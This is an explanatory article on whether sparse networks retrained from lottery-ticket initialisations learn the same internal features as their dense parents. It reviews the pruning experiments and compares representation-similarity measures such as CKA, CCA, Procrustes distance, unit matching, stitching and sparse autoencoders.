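# Whether pruned networks retrained from sparse initialisations learn the same internal features as dense networks

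## Pruning, retraining, and what "the same features" could mean

Pruning removes weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Engineers prune trained networks to save memory and computation, and they can often remove 90% of the weights without losing accuracy if they train the remaining ones for a while afterwards. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) reset the surviving weights to their values before training, trained the smaller network alone, and found that it matched the full network's accuracy. The retrained network may have learned the same internal features as the full network, or it may reach similar answers by other means, and accuracy can't show which.

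### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Layers are made of units. A unit is a single neuron or, in networks that process images, a convolutional channel, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the image. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's representation of a fixed set of inputs is the set of its units' activations on those inputs.

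Training begins from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes small random batches of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the batch. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Any weight in a dense network can be non-zero, while a sparse network has a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight, that holds some weights at zero throughout training. The sparse network's weights are m ⊙ W, where m is the mask, W is the weights and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Sparsity is the share of weights held at zero, so at 90% sparsity only 10% of the weights can be non-zero.

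### Iterative magnitude pruning

The usual way to find a good mask is iterative magnitude pruning, which runs as follows:

1. Give the dense network random weights, W₀, and start with a mask that keeps everything.
2. Train the network to completion.
3. Rank the surviving weights by absolute size and remove the smallest, typically 20% of them.
4. Rewind: reset each surviving weight to its value in W₀, or to its value a short way into the first training run.
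5. Train again under the new mask, and repeat from step 3 until the network is sparse enough.

*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the sparsity after i rounds at pruning rate p as 1 − (1 − p)ⁱ. At 20% a round, seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights and fifteen leave about 3.5%. Each round requires a full training run, so the procedure is a poor way to reduce training. Researchers use it mainly to learn what sparse networks can do.

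Frankle and Carbin pruned each layer of their small networks separately, but ranked the convolutional weights of deeper networks across all layers. The first convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, has 1,728 weights and the last has 2.35 million, so pruning every layer at the same rate would have turned the small layers into bottlenecks.

The mask comes from the end of dense training, so it carries information about the data even after every surviving weight is reset to its random starting value.

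### The original result and its control

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a dense, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can be trained alone from its original weights to match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its random initial weights happened to suit training.

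The simplest network tested was LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network of 266,000 weights trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. A ticket with about 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network. As pruning continued, test accuracy rose to more than 0.3 percentage points above the dense network's with 13.5% of the weights left, then fell back to the dense network's level at 3.6%. Three convolutional networks of 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, gained up to 3.5 percentage points in accuracy and stayed more accurate than their dense versions while more than 2% of the weights remained.

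The control experiment showed that the mask alone could not explain the tickets' success. It kept each mask but drew new random weights. On LeNet, the accuracy of these reinitialised networks began to fall when 21.1% of the weights remained, against 2.9% for the tickets. At 21%, they took about two and a half times as long as the tickets to reach their lowest validation loss, and their accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

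Frankle and Carbin also investigated why the original starting weights worked better than new ones. The tickets' weights moved further during dense training than the weights that pruning later removed, so they had not started close to their trained values. Drawing new weights from the tickets' own lopsided starting distribution helped little. Yet tickets tolerated a good deal of noise in their starting weights, and they still beat reinitialised ones when the noise was three times the standard deviation of the initialisation. Their advantage seems to have depended on roughly which starting value each connection had.

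The control is informative only when the network is sparse enough. Frankle and Carbin confirmed an earlier finding that VGG-19 can lose up to 80% of its weights, restart from new random weights, and still match its dense accuracy. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a random mask gave full accuracy in the related network VGG-16 while more than 16.8% of the weights remained. In ResNet-20, a much smaller network, a random mask did so only while more than 80% remained. A sparsity that is harmless in one network can be severe in another, and any comparison of features has to take that into account.

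The basic finding has held up beyond the setting where it was first shown. For instance, in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) generally found winning tickets in Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Results worsened at very high sparsity.

### Why larger networks needed a later starting point

The original recipe failed on deeper networks at standard learning rates. Frankle and Carbin got it to work only by lowering the learning rate or by raising it gradually from zero at the start of training. Frankle and colleagues then traced the failure to the noise in SGD. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, with the training examples in different random orders, and measured error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights, W₁ and W₂. Networks on this line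 have weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α running from 0 to 1. They called the starting weights stable if error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line.

LeNet was stable from its random initialisation. Every other dense network was unstable at initialisation, and error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. The larger networks became stable during training, ResNet-20 after 3% of it and ResNet-50 on ImageNet (a collection of more than a million photographs) after 20%.

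Pruned subnetworks followed the same pattern, but sooner. At the highest sparsities tested, they reached full accuracy only when they were stable. Rewinding to a slightly later point in training made them both stable and accurate. That point was step 500 of 63,000 for ResNet-20 and epoch 5 of 90 for ResNet-50, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The link between stability and accuracy is a correlation, but the case is stronger because the learning-rate changes that had made the original recipe work also made the subnetworks stable.

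Frankle and colleagues stopped using "winning ticket" for a subnetwork rewound to a step after 0, because its weights are no longer random, and called it "matching" instead. Later papers, including *One Loop, Two Gains*, use "winning ticket" whether the subnetwork is rewound to step 0 or to a later step. The difference matters when comparing features because a ResNet-50 ticket rewound to epoch 5 starts with weights from five epochs of dense training, so some of the features it shares with the dense network may predate its own training.

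### Three starting conditions, and two methods that keep the trained weights

Three kinds of sparse network recur in this research. A winning ticket has the pruning mask and rewound weights of the dense network. A reinitialised ticket has the same mask but new random weights. A random sparse network has a random mask and random weights. The table gives the accuracies Frankle and colleagues measured, with tickets rewound to step 0 and LeNet cut to 3.5% of its weights. Dense LeNet scored 98.3%.

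| Starting condition | Mask | Starting weights | LeNet, MNIST | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning ticket | from pruning | original | 98.2% | 73.7% (not a winner) |
| Reinitialised ticket | from pruning | new random | 97.5% | 73.4% |
| Random sparse network | random | random | 96.7% | 73.1% |

On LeNet, the random sparse network made nearly twice as many errors as the ticket, although the accuracy gaps look small. On ResNet-50, the would-be ticket fell 2.4 points short of the dense network and barely beat the controls, a failure that rewinding later repaired. The accuracy gaps also complicate comparisons of features. If a reinitialised ticket has different features from the dense network, the reason may be its new weights, or it may be that it learned the task less well.

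Frankle and Carbin found that reinitialised tickets, which keep the mask but not the original initial weights, beat random sparse networks on LeNet, but not clearly on any convolutional network. They suggested that MNIST, the dataset used to train LeNet, was a special case because only some parts of its images contain useful information, so connections to some pixels are more useful than others.

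Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, offer another reason why masks transfer badly. The units in a layer have no natural order, so units that detect the same pattern in two networks can be at different positions, and a mask made for one network then removes the wrong connections in the other. They trained two dense networks, matched units whose activations correlated, and rearranged the mask to suit the second network. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, accuracy was 88.7% with the unchanged mask, 89.4% with the rearranged mask, and 91.2% with the original ticket. These runs could start from an early checkpoint of the second network, so the control is milder than one with fresh random weights. Still, the gain suggests that a mask holds usable information that does not show up under plain reinitialisation.

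Two other retraining methods look similar and answer a different question. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, set them side by side with weight rewinding, the method that produces tickets:

- Fine-tuning continues from the final trained weights at a small, fixed learning rate, usually the last one of the original training run.
- Learning-rate rewinding also continues from the final trained weights, but goes back to the larger learning rates of an earlier stage.
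- Weight rewinding takes both the weights and the learning rate back to that earlier stage.

Learning-rate rewinding was at least as accurate as weight rewinding in all of Renda and colleagues' tests, although *Reproducibility Study* (2021) found it a poor choice on a larger network, WRN-16-8. Both methods that keep the trained weights provide weak evidence about relearning, because those weights already encode the dense network's features. Finding the features again after retraining shows only that pruning and further training did not destroy them. The same is true of the pruning solution, the sparse network that results from pruning a trained dense one and from which a ticket derives.

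### What the result does not establish

Frankle and Carbin's experiments show that a certain subnetwork can be trained alone, but not what the same weights do when trained with the rest of the network. People often take the lottery ticket hypothesis to mean that dense training works by finding this subnetwork, the "winning ticket", and training it while the other weights contribute nothing. Frankle and Carbin proposed this as a separate conjecture, which they said they had not tested.

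Training a ticket (the sparse subnetwork left after pruning) on its own differs from training the same weights within the dense network. In the dense network, each unit's sum includes the weights that pruning will later remove, so the error signal reaching the ticket's weights also depends on them. Without those weights, the same starting values produce different activations from the first step.

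*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which their later work on linear connectivity replaced, measured how far apart a subnetwork's weights end up when it is trained alone and when it is trained inside the dense network. For LeNet tickets with 10.7% of the weights, trained both ways with the data in the same order, the straight-line distance between the results was 48.1. Two runs of the ticket alone with different data orders ended only 20.7 apart, so removing the other weights changed the outcome more than reshuffling the data did. For random subnetworks, the distance between training alone and training inside the dense network was 75.7, so a ticket ends nearer to its dense counterpart than a random subnetwork does, though not in the same place. Distance between weights is only a rough guide to distance between features, since quite different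 weights can compute the same thing.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge or the presence of fur. It usually corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted sum of the units' activations that rises when the property is present. Often the direction involves several units, but sometimes it lines up with a single unit, which we can then call a fur detector, for example.

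One reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A layer of 100 units may then represent several hundred features, with most units contributing to many of them.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, units that detect wheels, windows and car bodies might feed a later unit that detects cars, and these units and the weights between them form a circuit. A circuit describes how a network computes the features it represents at one point from those at an earlier point.

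Most lottery ticket research has tested whether a ticket works. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) ask what it preserves inside the network. To answer this directly, they had to build a toy network with known features. In ordinary networks, researchers rely on indirect measures, which test for different kinds of sameness.

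### Levels of sameness

Two networks can be "the same" in at least six senses, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

1. Equal accuracy. Both networks get the same share of test inputs right. They may fail on different inputs: two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of the test set.
2. Equal outputs on each input. The networks give the same answer every time or, in a stricter version, the same probabilities. The inside of each network remains open.
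3. Activations equal up to a linear map. Some fixed matrix converts one network's activations in a layer into the other's, for every input. Whatever a weighted sum can read from one layer, another weighted sum can then read from its counterpart.
4. The same features. The directions that each network actually computes with stand for the same properties. Suppose one network has a unit for redness and a unit for roundness, and another has a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference. A linear map converts either pair into the other, yet the two networks respond to different things.
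5. The same features in the same units. If unit 17 detects fur in the dense network, unit 17 detects fur in the sparse one.
6. The same circuit. The features also arise in the same way, from the same earlier features through connections that play the same part.

The conditions are ordered roughly by how much each demands, but meeting a higher one does not always mean meeting those below it. Two networks may match in one middle layer and still give different outputs because their later layers differ. Two networks may also use the same circuit with the units in a different order, which meets the sixth condition in substance but fails the fifth.

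Level 5 makes sense for a winning ticket because this kind of pruning removes individual weights and mostly leaves the units in place. In LeNet, Frankle and Carbin found that each unit kept about the same fraction of its incoming connections as its layer kept overall. Unit 17 of the ticket also starts with some of the same weights as unit 17 of the dense network. A reinitialised ticket doesn't share these starting weights, so it would probably fail at level 5 even if it had learned every feature of the dense network, and a fair test has to allow for reordered units. Level 6 is especially difficult under heavy pruning because a sparse network can share a circuit exactly only if the connections it lost did not contribute to that circuit.

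### The seed baseline

Suppose a winning ticket scores 0.8 against the dense network it came from, on a measure of activation similarity that runs from 0 to 1. This score alone does not show that pruning has changed a fifth of the representation, because two dense networks trained the same way from different random starting weights will also score below 1. Their similarity is called the seed baseline, after the "seed" that fixes a computer's random numbers. If the baseline is also 0.8, the ticket differs from its parent no more than a second dense network trained from a new seed would. If the baseline is 0.95, pruning and retraining have changed something that a new seed does not.

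Adnan and colleagues give an example that uses outputs instead of activations. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 networks that started from the same ticket gave different answers on 3.5% of images. Networks that used the ticket's mask on the early weights of another dense network disagreed with each other on 11.3%. Most of the gap between 3.5% and 11.3% is what a change of seed produces anyway, since networks pruned independently from different seeds disagreed on 9.3%. Part of the rest may come from lower accuracy, because networks that make more errors can disagree on more images.

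A winning ticket needs a second comparison, because it might resemble the dense network only because they share starting weights. The baseline for this comparison is a pair of dense networks trained from the same starting weights with different data orders. The similarity between these two networks may be below 1, since in Frankle and colleagues' interpolation test, copies of every network except the smallest reached separate solutions from the same random starting weights.

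## How representations are compared

Whether a sparse network seems to resemble a dense one can depend on the measure used. In *Investigating Similarity Metrics for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues compared a heavily pruned image classifier with the dense network it came from. One measure of similarity fell to just above 0.3 in the middle layers, while another never fell below 0.75. The measures respond to different kinds of change, so they test for different kinds of similarity.

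### Activation matrices

Most comparisons start by running both networks on the same n inputs. The activations of one layer in the dense network form a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and the corresponding layer of the sparse network forms a matrix Y. Subtracting each column's mean removes differences in average activity and leaves only how each unit's response varies across the inputs.

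In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues treat a unit as a vector with n entries and a layer as the space of all weighted sums of its units' vectors. Two layers can then span the same space even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other. For convolutional channels, they count each position in each image as a separate row, so 5,000 images with 8 × 8 positions each give a matrix with 320,000 rows and one column per channel.

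The number of inputs affects how reliable the scores are. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA, a measure explained below, gave stable scores with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, while a version that depends mainly on each image's closest neighbours needed 30,000.

### Canonical correlation, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds the best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, giving ρ₂, and continues until the narrower layer, with p units, has no directions left. The usual summary is the average:

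mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Multiplying X or Y by any invertible matrix leaves this score unchanged, because the same weighted sums can still be formed. For two layers of equal width, a score of 1 means that a linear map converts one layer's activations into the other's, which is level 3 on the sameness scale above.

This flexibility causes two problems. First, a layer with at least as many units as inputs can generally reproduce any pattern over those inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that every measure unaffected by invertible linear maps then gives the same score whatever the layer has learned. In convolutional layers, counting each image position as a separate row of data usually avoids this. Second, CCA gives a direction with hardly any variance the same weight as one that accounts for most of the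 layer's variance.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) removes weak directions before running CCA. It finds each layer's principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, and keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. Raghu and colleagues argue that the removed directions are mostly noise. A linear map can change which directions are removed, so SVCCA is unaffected by such maps only when the same directions are kept.

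Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but weights the average:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum taken from X, xⱼ is the column of unit j, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Each hᵢ gets more weight if it accounts for more of the units' activity. These weights come from only one of the two layers and depend on its individual units, so Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive even to rotations. This sensitivity affects only scores below 1, because a perfect score still requires every correlation to be 1, as in plain CCA.

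### Centred kernel alignment and normalised Bures similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between inputs instead of directions. The matrix K = XXᵀ has an entry for every pair of inputs, which is large when the dense network's layer responds to both in a similar way. L = YYᵀ is the same table for the sparse network. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its common linear form, with centred columns, it is

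CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Rotating a layer's activations, reflecting them, reordering the units or multiplying all of them by one number leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Kornblith and colleagues defend this on the grounds that training by gradient descent is itself sensitive to such stretching, and that networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. The relation to CCA is easiest to see if the principal components of X are u₁, u₂, … with variances λ₁, λ₂, …, and those of Y are v₁, v₂, … with variances μ₁, μ₂, …:

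mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

Both formulas add up the overlaps between directions, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two directions. A few high-variance directions can therefore determine the score. In two CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds, Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers shared about 10 directions, the same as the number of classes, although each layer had 64 units.

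Normalised Bures similarity (NBS) uses the same two tables of inputs:

NBS = tr[(K^½ L K^½)^½] / √(tr K · tr L)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and the power ½ is the matrix square root. Rotation and uniform scaling leave it unchanged too. It depends less heavily than CKA on the strongest directions, because it uses the square roots of variances where CKA uses the variances themselves. It is also closely tied to an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is what remains between two sets of activations after the best possible rotation of one onto the other. If both matrices are scaled to unit size, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × NBS, so the two always rank pairs of networks in the same order.

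Suppose X has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and Y is the same except that the second unit's activations are ten times larger. CCA, PWCCA and SVCCA all give 1, CKA gives 0.71 and NBS gives 0.77. Before comparing the two, SVCCA discards Y's first unit because it explains less than 1% of Y's variance.

In the earlier example of redness and roundness, a rotation or reflection and a uniform scaling are enough to convert one network's pair of units into the other's, so CKA, NBS and CCA all give 1. Even a perfect score on any of these measures therefore cannot establish level 4, the same features. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly says that high CKA between two layers of one network shows that they arrange the inputs alike, not that one is a copy of the other.

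| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | What a perfect score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map | a linear map between the layers |
| SVCCA | an invertible linear map, if the same directions survive the cut | a linear map between the main directions |
| PWCCA | uniform scaling | a linear map between the layers |
| CKA, NBS | rotation, reflection, reordering of units, uniform scaling | equality up to those changes, a strict form of level 3 |

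The last column assumes equal widths and more inputs than units. In practice, scores fall between 0 and 1, and interpreting an intermediate score requires experiments.

### Tests of the measures

One way to test a similarity measure is to check whether it matches the same layer across two networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, then checked whether it was at the same depth. The matches were correct 99.3% of the time with CKA, but only 11.1% with PWCCA and between 9.9% and 15.1% with SVCCA, which is about chance level. On transformers, the networks used for language, all of the measures did much better than chance.

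In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity). PWCCA did badly on specificity when tested on the language model BERT. It scored the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

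CKA did badly on sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, weakest first, and compared the damaged layer with the original. They counted the damage as detected when a measure crossed the seed baseline, the similarity between the original and a network trained with a new seed. CKA crossed it only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative) had fallen from 80% to 63%; guessing would give 50%. The Procrustes distance crossed the baseline with about 85% of the components deleted and probe accuracy at about 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at about 75%.

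If a retrained sparse network keeps the dense network's strongest directions but loses many weaker ones, its CKA similarity to the dense network can stay as high as the seed baseline, even though it has lost information that a probe could have used.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in outputs. The other four use groups of networks, or layers, whose relations are known from how they were built. In the test closest to the question of features, the researchers added artificial clues about the correct label to the training data. The clues were reliable for some networks, partly reliable for others and random for the rest. A good measure should rate networks from the same group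 as more alike than networks from different groups.

The table below combines results from these tests. The *ReSi* rows come from ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes and BERT on film reviews. A separation score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly.

| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA | Procrustes (same ranking as NBS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the matching layer in another seed, small image networks (Kornblith and colleagues) | 11.1% | 9.9–15.1% | 99.3% | – |
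| Rank correlation with lost probe accuracy when components are missing, BERT (Ding and colleagues) | 0.87 | – | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Separating networks that rely on different features, ResNet-18 (Klabunde and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separating networks that rely on different features, BERT (Klabunde and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Rank correlation with difference in outputs, ResNet-18 (Klabunde and colleagues) | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

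No measure was best in every case. Averaged over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was the little-used Jaccard similarity, which finds each input's nearest neighbours in the two representations and measures how much the two sets overlap.

The near-perfect separation on ResNet-18 is encouraging, but the test was easy. A network that relies on a planted clue responds very differently when the clue is random, as it was in the test images, and its whole last layer changes. A pruned network that has lost a few of several hundred features would differ far less. The measures also seem to miss a lot. Among ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their seeds, none of the four measures in the table had a correlation with outputs above 0.30.

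Ding and colleagues trained 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and measured their accuracy on corrupted images, such as noisy ones. The networks' similarity on clean images hardly predicted the differences in this accuracy, with average rank correlations of 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. A ticket and its dense network could therefore generalise differently even when similarity scores are equal.

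### When CKA moves without a change in behaviour

A measure can also register a difference that has no effect on the network. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took a set of activations, left a fraction ρ of the inputs where they were, and shifted all the others by the same distance in one direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and shifted versions approaches

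ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the unshifted inputs‖² / (mean squared length of all inputs) × √D

where D estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. The limit is small when few inputs stay in place. The result also holds with the roles reversed, so moving a single outlier far enough pushes CKA close to zero even if every other input keeps its position. A later layer whose weights have no component along the shifted direction would produce exactly the same output as before.

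Davari and colleagues tested CKA on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network. They shifted the representations of one class of images without crossing a linear classifier's class boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell towards zero, although the same classifier sorted more than 90% of the images correctly in both. Moving the representation of a single image among tens of thousands had a similar effect, but only if it was moved far.

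They then retrained a network to reach chosen CKA values while imitating its original outputs. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the CKA between all of its layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered it. In the version with raised CKA, training had moved part of one class away from the other images, much as the theory describes, although they had not specified how the activations should change.

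High similarity scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one trained to memorise random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had fairly high CKA in both comparisons, yet their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful to a linear classifier. Kornblith and colleagues, by contrast, found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks than between trained ones, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up. This complicates comparisons between tickets and dense networks, because early layers may score well simply by passing on the structure of the images.

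Davari and colleagues noted that the problematic shifts may never occur in many applications of CKA, and they did not conclude that researchers should stop using it. They considered the danger greatest when nobody knows how a model was trained. Researchers usually control how both networks are trained in pruning experiments, but a network that lost accuracy on one class might shift only that class's representations. A single CKA value could not distinguish this from a small change across all classes.

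### Matching units one to one

The measures so far treat the layer as a whole. Unit matching asks whether individual units have counterparts. The researcher computes the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, then looks for the pairing π that maximises

(1/p) Σᵢ corr(xᵢ, y_π(i))

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing efficiently. Adnan and colleagues used this kind of pairing to carry a mask from one dense network to another.

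Two scores are useful for comparing a winning ticket with the dense network. The first pairs each unit with the unit in the same position, which tests for level 5 (the same features in the same units). The second uses the best pairing of units, which tests whether they have counterparts anywhere in the layer. A large gap between the scores would mean that retraining had moved features to new positions.

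A high matching score is stronger evidence than high CKA because rotating the activations generally lowers the matching score but leaves CKA unchanged. For example, if one network has units for redness and roundness and another has units for their sum and difference, the best correlation between their units is only about 0.7, assuming redness and roundness are uncorrelated and equally variable. A low score is harder to interpret because two networks can represent a feature equally well with no unit in common when the feature is spread over many units. Raghu and colleagues found signs of this in a layer of 512 units, where keeping 100 units gave lower accuracy than keeping the best 20 SVCCA directions. Those directions must therefore have involved five or more units each, on average.

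Kornblith and colleagues describe earlier work that matched groups of units between networks rather than single units. A group in one network matched a group in the other if weighted sums of the second group's activations could reproduce the first's. The largest matching groups in the middle layers were very small. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), however, finds corresponding layers of networks trained from different random seeds highly similar, so the result depends on the measure.

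### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher runs the dense network up to a chosen layer, converts that layer's activations with a linear map, and feeds them into the next layer of the sparse network. Training adjusts only the map. If the combined network is about as accurate as the sparse network alone, the dense network's layer contains the information that the sparse network's later layers use, in a form that a linear map can extract.

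Stitching tests a version of level 3 that counts only the features the later layers use. It ignores directions that have no effect on those layers, which CCA counts, and detects weak directions that they rely on, which CKA overlooks. Stitching a dense network's early layers to a ticket's later ones shows only whether the dense features are enough for the ticket. The dense layers might contain other features that the ticket has lost, so a full comparison also requires stitching the ticket's early layers to the dense network's later ones.

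The trained map that joins the two networks can make their features look more similar than they are. When the networks are joined near the output, the remaining layers need little more than the image's class, which a map trained on labels may be able to extract from quite different features. Training the map to reproduce the second network's activations instead of the correct labels reduces this risk. A control with untrained early layers shows how much accuracy the map and later layers can achieve without learned early features. Stitching together two dense networks trained from different seeds gives a baseline for the effect of the seed alone.

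### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

When features do not line up with units, a researcher has to find their directions before matching them. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to do this. "Sparse" refers here to its activity, since only a few of its outputs are active at once, and has nothing to do with pruned weights. In the form given in *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses one to find where language models differ in performance, it has two steps:

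f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector f of latents, and the decoder uses them to produce x̂, an approximation of x. σ replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the error between x and x̂ while keeping most latents at zero, either by penalising their total activity (L1) or by keeping only the k largest (TopK). Each latent's decoder weights define a direction in the layer, and the set of directions is called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature, which would allow a test of level 4.

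*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. If every photograph with a wheel also shows a window, one latent could represent both.

A more serious difficulty is that the dictionary depends on the autoencoder's own random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens (pieces of text) in the same order. Only the seed differed. They paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine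 similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Autoencoders trained from different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. The share was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Adding more seeds increased the number of latents with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

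Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and tested how well the description predicted when the latent was active. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well, which suggests they were not all noise. One autoencoder had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865, while its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. A feature missing from one autoencoder may therefore still be present in the network.

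The overlap depends on the method. Larger dictionaries shared fewer latents, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK ones. Earlier work with smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

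Dictionary matching needs a baseline that compares two autoencoders trained on the same dense network, using the same layer, dictionary size and training data, as well as one that compares two dense networks with different seeds. If 42% of the latents match between a dense network and its ticket, but two autoencoders trained on the dense network alone also share 42%, the result does not show that pruning changed the features.

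Giving the dense network's autoencoder and the ticket's the same random seed might inflate the overlap between their latents. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers. Comparing directions also requires the two networks' units to correspond, which is plausible for a ticket but not for a reinitialised one. In that case, it is safer to match latents by how their activity correlates over the same inputs.

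### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by learning one for both networks. It receives the dense network's activations x_D and the sparse network's activations x_S for the same input, and produces a single list of latents:

f = σ(W_D x_D + W_S x_S + b)

Two decoders then rebuild x_D and x_S separately from f, so each latent has one direction in each network. If both directions have substantial length, the latent helps to describe both networks. If one has a length close to zero, the latent is specific to the other network. The two directions can differ, so units in one network need not correspond to units in the other.

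Features that always occur together can mislead a crosscoder. If the dense network represents fur and the pruned network represents ears, and every furry animal in the data has visible ears, one latent can describe both networks and suggest a shared feature that doesn't exist. Conversely, a penalty on activity can shrink a faint direction to zero, which makes a shared feature look exclusive to one network. A crosscoder trained on two dense networks with different seeds shows how many exclusive latents to expect without pruning.

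### What a sound comparison needs

A comparison of a sparse and a dense network should use several measures with different weaknesses. CKA is good at recognising corresponding layers, and Procrustes or NBS is better at detecting the loss of weaker directions. None of these measures can show that the features are the same, so a claim about features also needs unit or dictionary matching. Davari and colleagues also recommend using several measures and interpreting each result in terms of the kind of similarity it tests.

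Every similarity score needs a baseline from networks of the same architecture and width trained from different seeds. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks are more similar across seeds, with CKA approaching 1, so a score of 0.9 could be high for a narrow network and low for a wide one. Early layers can score well without training, so it also helps to compare the trained dense network with the ticket before retraining. For a ticket rewound to a later step, that score shows how much similarity the ticket started with.

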